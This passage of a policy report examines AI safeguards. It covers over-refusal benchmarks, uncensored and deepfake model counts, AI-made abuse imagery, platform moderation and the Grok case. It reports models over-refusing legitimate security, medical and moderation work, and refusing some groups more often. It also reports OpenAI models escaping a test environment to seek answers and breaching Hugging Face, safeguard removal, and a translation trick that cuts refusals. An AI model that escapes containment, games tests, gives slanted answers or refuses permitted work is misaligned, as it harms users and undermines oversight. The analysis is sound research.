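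Worst-case tests help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, but they do not directly prevent any of these harms. Developers have so far used them to study catastrophic risks, a focus the UN's criteria support because the possible harm is so severe. The same approach would work for a speech model that clones voices or an image model that edits photographs. The developer could remove its own safeguards and test what an ordinary abuser could then do to a particular person. This would cost far less than simulating a million-dollar attacker, as OpenAI did, because an ordinary abuser does not need advanced training methods, only a model that no longer refuses requests.

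## Tests of what safeguards cost legitimate users

People who use a model as its developer released it are subject to all its refusals, though some have good reason to ask for what it declines. For example, a forum moderator might paste in abusive posts to decide how to deal with them, or a security engineer might ask how an attack works so they can stop it. Researchers call mistakenly refusing such requests over-refusal, and since 2023 they have built tests to count these refusals.

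### Counting mistaken refusals

Most of these tests use prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, with the phrase "kill a process", which means to stop a computer program. XSTest matches 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use similar words. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that the model refuses (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026), so a model that refuses 10 of them scores 4%. The unsafe prompts are scored separately, so a model can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or answering everything.

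OR-Bench later applied the idea to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also refused harmless requests more often. This suggests that developers cannot make models safer without increasing over-refusal.

Newer evidence is mixed on whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no linear correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while the figures for a small DeepSeek model were 0.26% and 29.71%. Both rates were low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%) and high for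 the Indian model Airavata (40.70% and 11.70%). But *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, for instance, scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

The two results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Al Hasan and Biswas treat a harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe even if the model didn't refuse, so a model can score well without refusing much. They also included some weak models that both respond unsafely to toxic prompts and refuse harmless ones, which would hide a trade-off among the better models. A developer that tightens a filter will block more toxic and harmless requests alike, but another developer could still build a model that tells them apart more accurately.

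### What recent models refuse

XSTest has become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. Jordan (2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to current models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. About half of Opus 5's refusals came from a filter outside the model.

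A general test can also miss how safeguards affect one profession. Weidener's team at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. In one task, the harmless version asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein. The borderline version names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version names a toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. The team also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, which every model ought to refuse. It sent each task prompt to 19 models five times. The table shows how often seven of the models refused each kind of prompt.

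| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues score a model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 78.7 points, while Opus 4.7 scores 23.4 and Gemini 13.2. This measure counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is questionable because those prompts still describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be the first step toward an antidote. If the measure uses openly harmful prompts instead of dual-use ones, Gemini scores nearly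 as high as Grok.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless prompts, more than double the 33.3% that Opus 4.6 refused. Both versions refused every dual-use and every openly harmful prompt, so the newer version could not have added protection on those prompts.

Some of this strictness comes from outside the model's weights. Anthropic's service marked its refusals of the openly harmful prompts as filtered content, and it listed safety policy as the reason for these and nearly all its other refusals. Weidener's team therefore treats the results as a measure of the whole service. Downstream developers can't be much more precise without the separate counts of filter and model refusals that Ranking Digital Rights asks for.

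Refusals also cause more disruption when a model works through a long job alone. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated pipeline ends the run. If a model has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing each step of a five-step job, and the refusals are independent, the job has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finishing.

### Moderation, medicine and rights work

In the invented moderation tool, the filter blocked 46% of all requests. Real models do better at a similar task, though not well. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on about 47,000 abusive English texts, asking them to remove the abuse and keep the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection of texts to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These rates include answers that did the task but added a moral lecture,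 so the share of requests that got no usable answer must be lower. Models were more likely to refuse texts with more toxic content, while swear words mattered less.

A refusal can also become a decision about someone else's speech. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) tested how well the model detected hate speech in memes. The model refused to process some of them, and the paper counted every refusal as a finding that the meme was hateful. That may be reasonable in an experiment, but a platform that did the same would remove people's posts because its tool had failed to judge them.

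Models rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions in nine languages to four commercial models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash none. Refusals were more common when models had to act on instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models controlled a robotic attendant and refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Most refused fewer than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that carried out fewer harmful instructions didn't refuse more harmless ones, which agrees with Al Hasan and Biswas.

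Counting refusals misses answers that leave out what the patient needs. *IatroBench* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for giving equal weight to refusing to tell a joke and refusing to assess how urgently a patient needs care, and for ignoring harm from omission. A model can also be over-cautious by choosing the wrong label. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) looks at models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients and mark each one as supported, partially supported or unsupported. If a model marks a partially supported option as unsupported, specialists may never discuss it. The paper calls this clinical over-refusal, although its definition also covers the opposite mistake of marking such an option as fully supported.

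The evidence on sexual health is older and mostly anecdotal. In tests from August 2024, Llama 3.1-405B declined to assess the statement that sex between married couples is normal, on the grounds that it couldn't help facilitate sex between adults and minors. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists this among refusals whose explanations need improvement. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to answer a survey on abortion as 627 different women, and it refused for 52 to 64 of them in each of three runs. In one refusal, the model wrote that it could not "create content that promotes or condones abortion", though the task was only to choose survey answers.

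The closest measurements of how safeguards affect people who document human rights abuses come from general benchmarks. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused on average 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, and 3.3% of those touching on illegal activities. A person recording attacks on a minority or asking about a massacre is writing about the subjects that models refused most often.

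Models could often accurately answer the questions they refuse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 26 models and found that safety training made them refuse culturally sensitive questions more often but did not make the answers they gave less accurate. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open-weight models from five developers. When Frank removed the part of a model's internal activity that marks a topic as politically sensitive, most of the models tested gave accurate answers. Frank also found that censorship can continue after refusals stop, because the model gives slanted answers instead. Unlike a refusal, a slanted answer does not alert an investigator to look elsewhere.

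None of these teams tested a fiction-writing tool, so the argument about crime writers who need threatening dialogue remains plausible but untested.

### Security defence

The best data from a working setting comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts that defenders had written under attack. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

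Refusals were most common for the most urgent work. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing the gaps an intruder could use), 34.3% of those for help analysing malicious software and none of those for help reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which defenders said they were authorised, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%, so the statements account for most of the gap. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. Judging from the averages, only about one prompt in twenty included such a claim, so the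 size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The team also detected refusals by matching phrases and counted vague answers as refusals.

### Who gets refused more often

Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, a person said they were proud to be Jewish, and the related Llama-3-8B replied by declining to say anything discriminatory. Safeguards also worked less well for some groups when the prompts were hateful. Airavata, another model in the study, produced harmful content in response to 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study.

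Im's team found a similar pattern in moderation. They divided each target group's share of the refusals by its share of the texts, so a score of 1 means the models refuse texts about that group at the average rate. Abuse about nationality scored 1.63, religion 1.49 and political views 1.36, while gender scored 0.81. If abuse about nationality made up 10% of the abusive texts on a forum, it would account for about 16% of the refusals. Moderators on a site for migrants would have more to review by hand than moderators elsewhere, and the abuse might stay visible longer.

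In the abortion survey, the refusal rate was 8.1% when the imagined woman was white and 75.0% when her race was listed as "Other". The second group may have been very small, and a simulated survey may not show how the model would behave in a clinic. But the questions were identical, so the model was reacting to the description of the person.

The effect of safeguards is harder to compare across languages, because a model may write worse Thai than English even without them. To separate the effect of safety training from differences in language ability, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared each model with a copy whose refusals they had disabled by altering its weights. They tested four large open-weight models on 1,800 harmless but sensitive prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and used another model to judge which of the two answers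 was more helpful. They measured the loss of helpfulness from safety training in each language as the share of comparisons won by the copy without refusals. With invented numbers, if the copy won 40 of 100 comparisons in English and 55 of 100 in Korean, the loss would be 15 percentage points greater for Korean speakers.

In most cases, safety training reduced the models' usefulness more in the other languages than in English, and many speakers of those languages also got less protection from harmful answers. In Chinese, safety training improved protection almost as much as in English, but most of the models still lost more usefulness. Qwen3 lost little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards hardly worked in them.

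On two of the three sets of prompts, outright refusals explained only a small part of the loss. Both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave fewer usable steps and covered less. This could explain why Im's team found fewer refusals in most other languages than in English. It also means a company checking only refusal rates could conclude that its Korean and English users get the same service. Yoon's team used machine-translated prompts and an automated judge, so small gaps between languages deserve little weight.

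Refusal rates that are low on average can still vary by language. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English, German or Spanish, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. People with few doctors nearby may rely more on chatbots for medical information, so a refusal restricts their access more severely.

A developer might justify refusing 5% of harmless questions on a dangerous subject. Under BSR's proposed non-discrimination test, it would need a separate justification for refusing one group's questions twice as often as everyone else's, and none of these studies offers one. To show it passes the test, a developer would have to report over-refusal rates for each language and group.

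### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, encountered an over-refusal while responding to a security breach. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system broke into its servers through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

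Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The analysis required them to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. They then ran the analysis on the company's own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days and that no stolen credentials left its systems. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

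On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual filters, and they escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers. So the safeguards that stopped the defender's work did not apply to the attacker.

The episode set off a public argument. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik says restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". The analyst Shrenik Kothari replies that American developers should redesign who gets access to what rather than simply remove their guardrails. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue called for more powerful models "without restrictions" for all defenders, although the company wrote in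 its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

One episode can show that guardrails block defenders in a real emergency, which a benchmark can't, but it can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the models or publish the blocked requests, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter or the model's training was responsible, or whether different wording would have worked. Fortune (2026) describes a single unnamed American model, while Hugging Face refers to multiple models and providers. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so it had a reason to emphasize that guardrails got in its way. OpenAI had a strong reason to dispute the account, but instead offered Hugging Face special access to its models.

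Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to recover, because its engineers could run a large model themselves and someone had published a good enough one. A hospital with two IT staff would probably have lacked the machines and the time to do the same.

### Remedies that keep the protection

A model can give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. OpenAI has moved in this direction with what it calls safe completions, and *IatroBench* takes this as a sign that the company recognises the harm rigid refusals do. Its models' refusals have also changed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that 94% of GPT-4o's refusals contained an apology, compared with 4% of GPT-5.3's, while the share that offered the user an alternative apparently rose from 4% to 85%. The newer refusals may be more useful, but these figures don't show that users got what they needed.

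In Weidener's test, the models refused 20.0% of the harmless prompts and gave only hedged or incomplete answers to another 18.0%. Incomplete answers can cause a separate problem for legitimate users, because a researcher may not notice that a step is missing. Partial answers suit requests where one part is plainly dangerous, and a good one would include a note on what was left out.

Im's team also tried a simpler workaround. They translated the English abuse into Chinese, had the models clean it up and translated the result back, and the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Moderators could use this method now. It works because the models' refusals are weaker in Chinese, so people with worse intentions could exploit the same gap, and a developer that closes it will also stop the method from working for moderators.

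Weidener and colleagues give some indirect evidence that limits set for each product can work. They sent 36 of their prompts to five models under several versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a downstream developer writes. For the three models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, the refusal rate varied by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points depending on the wording. All three refused almost nothing under the standard wording, so the other versions must mostly have made them stricter. A company building a children's tutor on one of these models could therefore make it much stricter with a few sentences.

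The two Claude models moved by 6.7 points at most. Weidener's team suspects that a filter in the model developer's service makes the decision. If so, a downstream developer's instructions can't loosen it, and only the model developer can offer another setting. The models' stability also guards against customers who lie about their purpose.

Verified access tries to solve this problem. The developer checks who a customer is, outside the conversation, and then relaxes particular limits for that account. Campbell's results are a good reason to check this way, because a claim typed into the prompt doesn't prove who the customer is and seems to make refusals more likely. OpenAI runs such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. OpenAI says Hugging Face's teams are using the models to improve their defences.

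So far this shows only that the arrangement exists. Evidence that it works would include the refusal rate for verified defenders before and after they joined, the time an application takes, and the number of people who gained access under false pretences. Access also has to come in time, and Hugging Face joined after it had analysed the attack elsewhere. A developer could approve hospitals, utilities and emergency response teams in advance, but small organisations are the least likely to apply before they need help. Verified access also doesn't help people who can't prove a professional role, such as a volunteer recording abuses in a country where registering as an investigator would be dangerous.

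### Is some over-refusal a fair price?

Defenders of strict safeguards reply that refusing a legitimate user is less harmful than helping a malicious one. A biologist who gets a refusal loses an afternoon, while a model that helps somebody release a pathogen may cause thousands of deaths. If so, a developer should accept a great many mistaken refusals to prevent one such release. Human rights law can allow this. BSR notes that most rights aren't absolute, and that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states limit free expression when the limits are provided by law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public health.

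The risk of catastrophe justifies over-refusal only to the extent that over-refusal adds protection. In Weidener's test, Opus 4.7 refused 43 more of every 100 harmless prompts than Opus 4.6 did, but no more of the openly harmful ones. Those extra refusals aren't justified, however much weight one gives to preventing a catastrophe. Grok 4.20 also refused all the openly harmful prompts, but only 3.0% of the harmless ones, so on this test a developer could block the openly harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones.

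The test may be too easy to show whether a stricter filter prevents more harm. Each model received the 15 openly harmful prompts five times, and a perfect record on 75 attempts is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. The prompts also made their purpose explicit, whereas a capable attacker would disguise it as ordinary research. A filter that refuses most protein design might stop disguised requests that a more discriminating one lets through. This possibility is the strongest argument for the stricter filter, and a developer could check it by sending disguised requests to both versions and publishing the difference.

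Refusals also protect less when the same help is available elsewhere. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of the 75 openly harmful attempts. Someone Claude refuses can try one of them, so how much Claude's refusal adds to safety depends on how much better Claude would have been at the task. For the most capable models that difference may be large, which is a reason to be stricter with them.

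There is therefore a good case for strict safeguards in a few subjects where a single failure could kill many people, provided that the developer tests what the safeguards achieve and lets verified researchers through. The case is weak in most of the other fields tested here. For example, refusing to help harden a server leaves it vulnerable. The case is weakest when models refuse unequally. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people nearly twice as often as harmless prompts in general, and the extra refusals prevented no harm.

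## Counts of modified models in circulation

People have removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight models and put the modified versions online. Researchers and journalists have tried to count these models, mostly on Hugging Face. Removing safeguards is clearly routine by now, but finding out who uses the models and for what is much harder.

### Text models that no longer refuse

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in *Future Internet*, reports the widest search for modified models. It used a program to find Hugging Face repositories (pages where people publish a model's files) with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the program had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

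WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, covers only models altered by one recent method. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article from the same month, relies on the creator of a tool for removing guardrails. He said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in the tool looking popular, and the article gives no independent count.

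Stokel-Walker (2026) reports the latest figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

The four totals overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many models more than once. They also don't form a trend, since the oldest total is the largest because the 2025 study used many more search words, including "roleplay", which also fits models made for interactive fiction. The tenfold rise that NPR reported may partly reflect people switching methods, since researchers at NCITE, a US consortium that studies counterterrorism, found that models altered in the newer way now outnumber those altered in other ways. The 2025 study, which covered more than one method, found that growth was fastest in late 2024 and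 seemed to slow in 2025, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable new models to modify.

A label doesn't prove that a model has lost its safeguards, so the study also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The sample covered the main model families but favoured larger and newer models, so the 80.0% is only a rough estimate for the other 8,588 repositories. Some smaller models complied as often as much larger ones, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary computers.

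Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models. Google told the Financial Times that removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. The tool's author said he had removed the safeguards from one new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. A developer that publishes weights in 2026 can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen altered copies, which counts against it under the UN's Guiding Principles. It can still argue that it tested what those copies could do and judged the danger acceptable, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

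### What repositories and downloads measure

Many repositories contain copies. The most active account in the 2025 study accounted for 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories and more than a fifth of the downloads. Accounts like this seem to belong to individuals who convert models into convenient formats and sizes, often starting from someone else's work. If one person published a model with its refusals removed, and two others each republished it in four sizes with a repository for each size, a search would find nine modified models, though only one person had removed the refusals.

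Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so repeat downloads can inflate the total. Running a model on a new rented server may mean downloading it again, so a researcher's nightly automated test could add 365 downloads in a year. Other errors make the total too low. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories, and people can share a downloaded model without leaving any record.

A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads when the study recorded 43.1 million for all modified models combined. The 8,608 modified-model repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the platform. Modified models are therefore a small part of what people do with open weights, but anyone who wants one has thousands to choose from.

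Some people who want a modified model have good reasons. WXXI News mentions security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Academics need such models too. Researchers comparing the cost of safety training across languages, for example, disabled the refusals of four models. A security engineer might also turn to a modified model after a hosted one refuses a request, though no count separates engineers from criminals.

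People mostly run modified models on their own machines, where developers can't see them. The 2025 study found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through a large online service. NPR's evidence of harmful use is mainly people's claims in forums and on social media.

The counts also give an old, weak model the same weight as a new, capable one. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request. One altered copy of such a model probably matters more to a hospital's security than hundreds of altered models from 2023.

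### Image models that imitate real people

Modified image models often consist of an original model and an add-on. Open-weight image models, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion or Black Forest Labs' Flux, can generate convincing pictures of invented people. Makers of deepfake variants usually use LoRA to train a small add-on file on photographs of one person, which works with the original model to produce new pictures of that person. The training requires few photographs and no specialist computer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021–2022 as a step change, because people without technical expertise could then misuse them too.

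Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, made the most careful count of these variants. They first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular platform for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Some of the people depicted were little known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

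The team then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. Just over 2,000 imitated a real person, and 96% of those imitated women. Variants imitating a real person made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants, although Flux had been out for only a few months. None of the descriptions the team read mentioned the depicted person's consent.

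The number of these variants that people use for sexual images is less certain. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and the true share may be much higher. The researchers also couldn't count variants that people exchange privately.

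### AI-made sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, counts images and videos instead of models. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 realistic AI-made images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the 2025 images were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it acted on that year. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its count of AI-made videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

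| Period | AI-made images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 (calculated from the IWF's figures) | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the half-year figure |

The figure of about 7,000 follows from the IWF's statement that images and videos together rose by 14% to 8,029 in 2025. If the organisation counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose steeply, so the headline increase of 40% looks less like steady growth. Totals can also jump because one offender makes a large set of images of the same child, but the increase in videos is too large to explain this way. The videos were also more extreme, with 65% in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw.

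The IWF can only count what it finds and recognises as AI-made. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), IWF researchers look for obvious mistakes in an image, among other signs, but better image models make fewer mistakes. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that analysts can sometimes tell a picture is synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never happened. The count therefore probably misses more pictures as the technology improves.

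These figures can't be traced to specific models either, because files often lack information about the model that produced them. The best evidence of a connection comes from a dark web forum that the IWF examined in December 2025. It offered 202 models, some of which offenders had trained to imitate identified victims of abuse. Casper and colleagues state that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

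### Between the download and the victim

Connecting a modified model to a victim would require knowing who downloaded it, what they made, where they sent it and whom it depicted. The counts cover the beginning and the end of this sequence. Those at the end come from Report Remove, a British service that helps children block intimate pictures of themselves online. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figure includes any digital manipulation, and many children will never have reported such an image or even seen it.

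To see what users request from image-editing tools, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published its own on Hugging Face. The tool recorded requests but never generated a picture. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) reports that it received 1,081 requests within a week, although nothing marked it as a tool for adult content. About 790 of the requests (73%) were sexual. Of these, about 650 sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and about 50 targeted a minor.

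These requests are much stronger evidence of intent than downloads. But one person could have sent many of them, and people who use a free online tool may differ from those who download a model. The experiment suggests that an ordinary image editor on a popular platform attracts many attempts at abuse, but it does not show how often they succeed.

### Hosting platforms as a point of control

A developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so critics increasingly look to the sites that distribute altered copies. According to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, still puts the duty on technology companies to "build tools which cannot be abused this way". Nobody has yet shown how to do that for open-weight models, which leaves much of the practical power with the distribution sites.

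Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people shown, and models designed to disrupt computer systems or write malicious code. The company may remove content or disable access to it, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies. But a model that simply no longer refuses requests doesn't clearly break these rules, because its maker may not have designed it for an attack.

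In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found other unrestricted models from the same account still available, along with models that other accounts openly promoted for the same purpose. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the rest. If it judges models mainly by how uploaders describe them, an uploader can avoid removal by changing the description.

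GitHub, which hosts software code, prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks. It told the Financial Times that it allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

Civitai had a similar weakness when Hawkins and colleagues studied it. Its rules against sexual depictions of real people covered what visitors saw on the site, such as sample pictures, but did not explicitly cover what a model could produce off the site. Civitai was much firmer about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no model there that was meant to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. A platform can evidently keep out certain models when it has a clear rule and looks for violations itself. The 202 models on the dark web forum show that some offenders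 go elsewhere, though such a forum is harder for a casual user to find.

Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hawkins and colleagues had found 197 such variants there in December 2024, though they had excluded rarely used ones. The models were still up more than a week after the 404 Media report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

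Hugging Face eventually removed some of the nudification tools it hosted. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained and that most of the uploaders it had identified a year earlier still had accounts. One user hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of political figures. After Transformer sent it a list of links, Hugging Face could no longer claim not to know about those tools, which strengthens the case under the UN's criteria that it contributes to the harm they do.

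The company has the most control over Spaces, the part of its site where people can try models that run on its cloud. It could filter and monitor these models as it could any hosted model. When AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026, seven complied with a request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. The difficulty of controlling open weights doesn't excuse this, because the company could block such requests without recalling any files.

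Acting against a few accounts could also remove most of the downloadable supply. In the 2025 study of text models, 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8% of recorded downloads. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning repeat offenders as well as deleting their models. However, the removal tool's author told NPR he was working to keep the tool available if platforms began taking down modified models, and platforms cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

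Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and unrestricted distribution to everyone. This seems right, particularly for image abuse, where many offenders may have little skill or persistence. It is unknown how many of them would give up if the files were harder to find. Platforms could at least make copying harder by sharing a list of banned model files, much as the IWF keeps a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images so that companies can recognise copies. Such a list could have helped Hugging Face spot unaltered copies from Civitai as users uploaded them, although a simple match would have missed files that had been changed slightly.

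## Cases of harm and of disputed limits

Individual cases come closer than download counts to connecting a model to a person it harmed, because regulators' files and court records show which company made which decision, and when. In one recent case, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on a social network run by the same corporate group. In another, Anthropic's Claude refused requests from a US public health agency that was using the version meant for the general public. The Pentagon later blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to lift its last two limits on military use of Claude.

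### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter a photograph of a real person by typing a short request. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users had Grok undress children in pictures and put them in sexualised positions, and that some pictures showed children suffering physical harm. Vergnolle cites a total of at least 23,000 sexual images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

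AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Of these images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

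The 2% figure is uncertain because Google's Gemini model judged the ages. If Gemini wrongly placed one adult in a hundred in the younger group, those errors would account for about half of the 2%. "Minimal attire" is also a wider category than illegal imagery. But the sample leaves little doubt that undressing women was a common use of the tool.

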